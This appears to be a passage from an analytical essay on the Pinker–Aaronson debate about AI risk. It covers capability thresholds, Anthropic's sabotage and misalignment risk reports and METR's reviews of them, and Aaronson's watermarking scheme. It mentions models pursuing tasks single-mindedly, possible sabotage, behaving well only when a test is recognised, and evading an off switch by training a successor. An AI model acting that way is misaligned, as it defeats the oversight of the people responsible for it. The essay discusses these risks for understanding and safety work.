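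These incidents show that the mechanism Pinker dismissed can operate on a small scale, but not how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because the testers had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards. As one remedy, the British institute stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests, which is the kind of patch Pinker recommends. But restricting one test environment doesn't remove a tendency to pursue a task too single-mindedly, which could cause harm in many kinds of work.

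### Pandemics and the Y2K bug

Aaronson had emphasised that his two models for reacting to AI, the sceptical mood of February 2020 and the alarm of March, were only a month apart. A single argument or example can make a person see the same facts differently, so reasonable people who started out close together can end up with views that seem far apart.

Pinker objected that the analogy equates exponential growth in the number of infectious people with exponential growth in intelligence. Infections are easy to count, and each new case is the same sort of thing as the last. If cases double every three days, 100 become about 100,000 in a month. But nobody knows what it would mean for intelligence to double. The computing power used to train language models has grown exponentially, but their scores on general tests tend to rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

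The objection is sound as a point about measurement, but Aaronson was comparing how people react to fast-growing things they don't understand, including the Internet, not claiming that intelligence was doubling. Someone preparing for AI needs an estimate of when systems will be able to do particular harmful things more than a measure of total intelligence. Systems could gain those abilities suddenly even if average scores rise steadily.

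Daniel Reeves, a reader who otherwise agreed with Aaronson, thought the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000, was a bad example of justified scepticism. He called it a case of the preparedness paradox, in which preparations prevent a disaster and then look unnecessary because it didn't happen. Programmers had dealt with Y2K much as Pinker would advise, by fixing one program after another. They could do this because they knew exactly what the fault was and when it had to be fixed.

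### Limits on size and on ability

A safety rule does not have to define intelligence. In the June thread, Araújo proposed banning AI research and enforcing the ban by controlling chip factories, which are few, expensive and hard to hide. He expected powerful states to continue the research anyway, but thought that better than letting any rich company do it. Aaronson thought a ban would require horrific worldwide surveillance, and asked what anyone would do if China rejected a limit on model size. Neither thought the lack of a definition was the obstacle.

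A limit on size is easy to write down, but Chinchilla outperformed models with several times as many parameters, so such a limit could allow a more capable model and forbid a less capable one. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities instead. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections or meet a higher standard of evidence that the model is safe.

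Anthropic's framework first focused on people who might misuse its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had also promised to address risks from the models' own behaviour once the models passed a certain threshold. As practice, the report assessed the models of summer 2025 and judged the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible".

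By the following August, Anthropic was assessing three kinds of danger, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Many of the company's safeguards are equally specific, such as reviewing code changes and running models in sealed-off environments. These assessments and safeguards are close to what Pinker recommended.

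Misalignment fits his scheme less well because the hazard isn't limited to one use. A model with the wrong aims could do harm in any job it had the skill for. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, though only as their best guess. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

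If they are right, the main protection will weaken as models improve. Pinker could answer that only certain abilities matter here, such as acting without being noticed. But sabotaging a company unnoticed would take planning, technical skill and an understanding of how people check the work, all of which are useful in ordinary jobs. Developers who try to make models better at those jobs will therefore tend to make them more capable of sabotage, whether or not one general ability underlies both.

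Thresholds also need definitions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data, but the question was still hard to settle. Deciding how much of AI research a model has automated is easier than deciding how intelligent it is, but it still takes judgement. Automating AI research is also a specific ability with very general effects, because faster research could lead models to reach every other threshold sooner.

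### Marking text written by AI

Aaronson's best-known work at OpenAI addressed one of the hazards Pinker named, machines that fool people. In autumn 2022 he devised a way to watermark a language model's output, so that someone could show with high confidence that a text came from that model.

Normally the program picks each next word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding few words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where *p* is the candidate's probability.

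Suppose the next word could be "big", with a probability of 0.75, or "large", with a probability of 0.25, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.8. "Big" scores 0.5^(1/0.75), or about 0.40, and "large" scores 0.8^(1/0.25), or about 0.41, so the program writes "large". Over many such choices, the program still picks "large" a quarter of the time, as it would without the watermark, so the quality of the writing doesn't suffer.

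But the chosen words tend to have high numbers, and anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers from the text without seeing the prompt. In ordinary text the numbers average 0.5. If the model has made a hundred choices between two equally likely words, the numbers for the chosen words will average about 0.67, and the chance of ordinary text scoring that high is less than one in a hundred million. The method can't add a signal where there is only one sensible continuation, as after "2+2=".

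OpenAI tested the scheme but didn't use it. Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that its leaders worried customers would dislike watermarks and move to a competitor without them. Google DeepMind adopted a very similar scheme but restricted who could check for the mark. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was watermarking Claude's text with a method descended from Aaronson's. It did so because of the EU's AI Act. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, in The Next Web, reports that since 2 August the act has required providers to mark AI output so that machines can detect it.

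Watermarking is far from a complete remedy. Translating a text into French and back can remove the watermark, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a person's own writing may carry it if they used Claude only to proofread. Watermarking will catch careless students more often than determined fraudsters. Still, it addresses one hazard, with a policy making it effective, and nobody had to define intelligence to produce the watermark or the policy. Watermarking did come from abstract theory, but that theory was about randomness and secret keys.

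### What theory has contributed

Pinker's doubt about theoretical foundations has otherwise held up fairly well. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson described progress in the field as "almost entirely empirical", with researchers trying things, seeing what works and publishing bar charts. After a few years of looking, he had no systematic answer to what theorists could add, only a collection of problems where they might help.

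One idea Aaronson discussed is an off switch that the model can't detect. Developers would hide a secret phrase in the model that shuts it down, and the model couldn't find the phrase by examining itself. Even then, the model might get around the switch, for example by training a successor that doesn't have it. Nobody yet knows how to precisely define an unremovable off switch.

Aaronson kept looking because methods that just happen to work may fail when it matters most. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful. It may keep behaving that way, or it may have said so because it recognised the test. Existing theorems are of little help in predicting what a model will do in situations unlike its training. This uncertainty applies as much to a system that sorts job applicants as to a superintelligence.

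When OpenAI recruited Aaronson, its safety team hoped that he could use famous theorems about how a weak but trustworthy checker can force a powerful, untrustworthy machine to tell the truth. The theorems apply only to claims stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" that way. Aaronson therefore needed a mathematical definition of good behaviour rather than of intelligence, and he suggested that finding one might be 90% of the problem.
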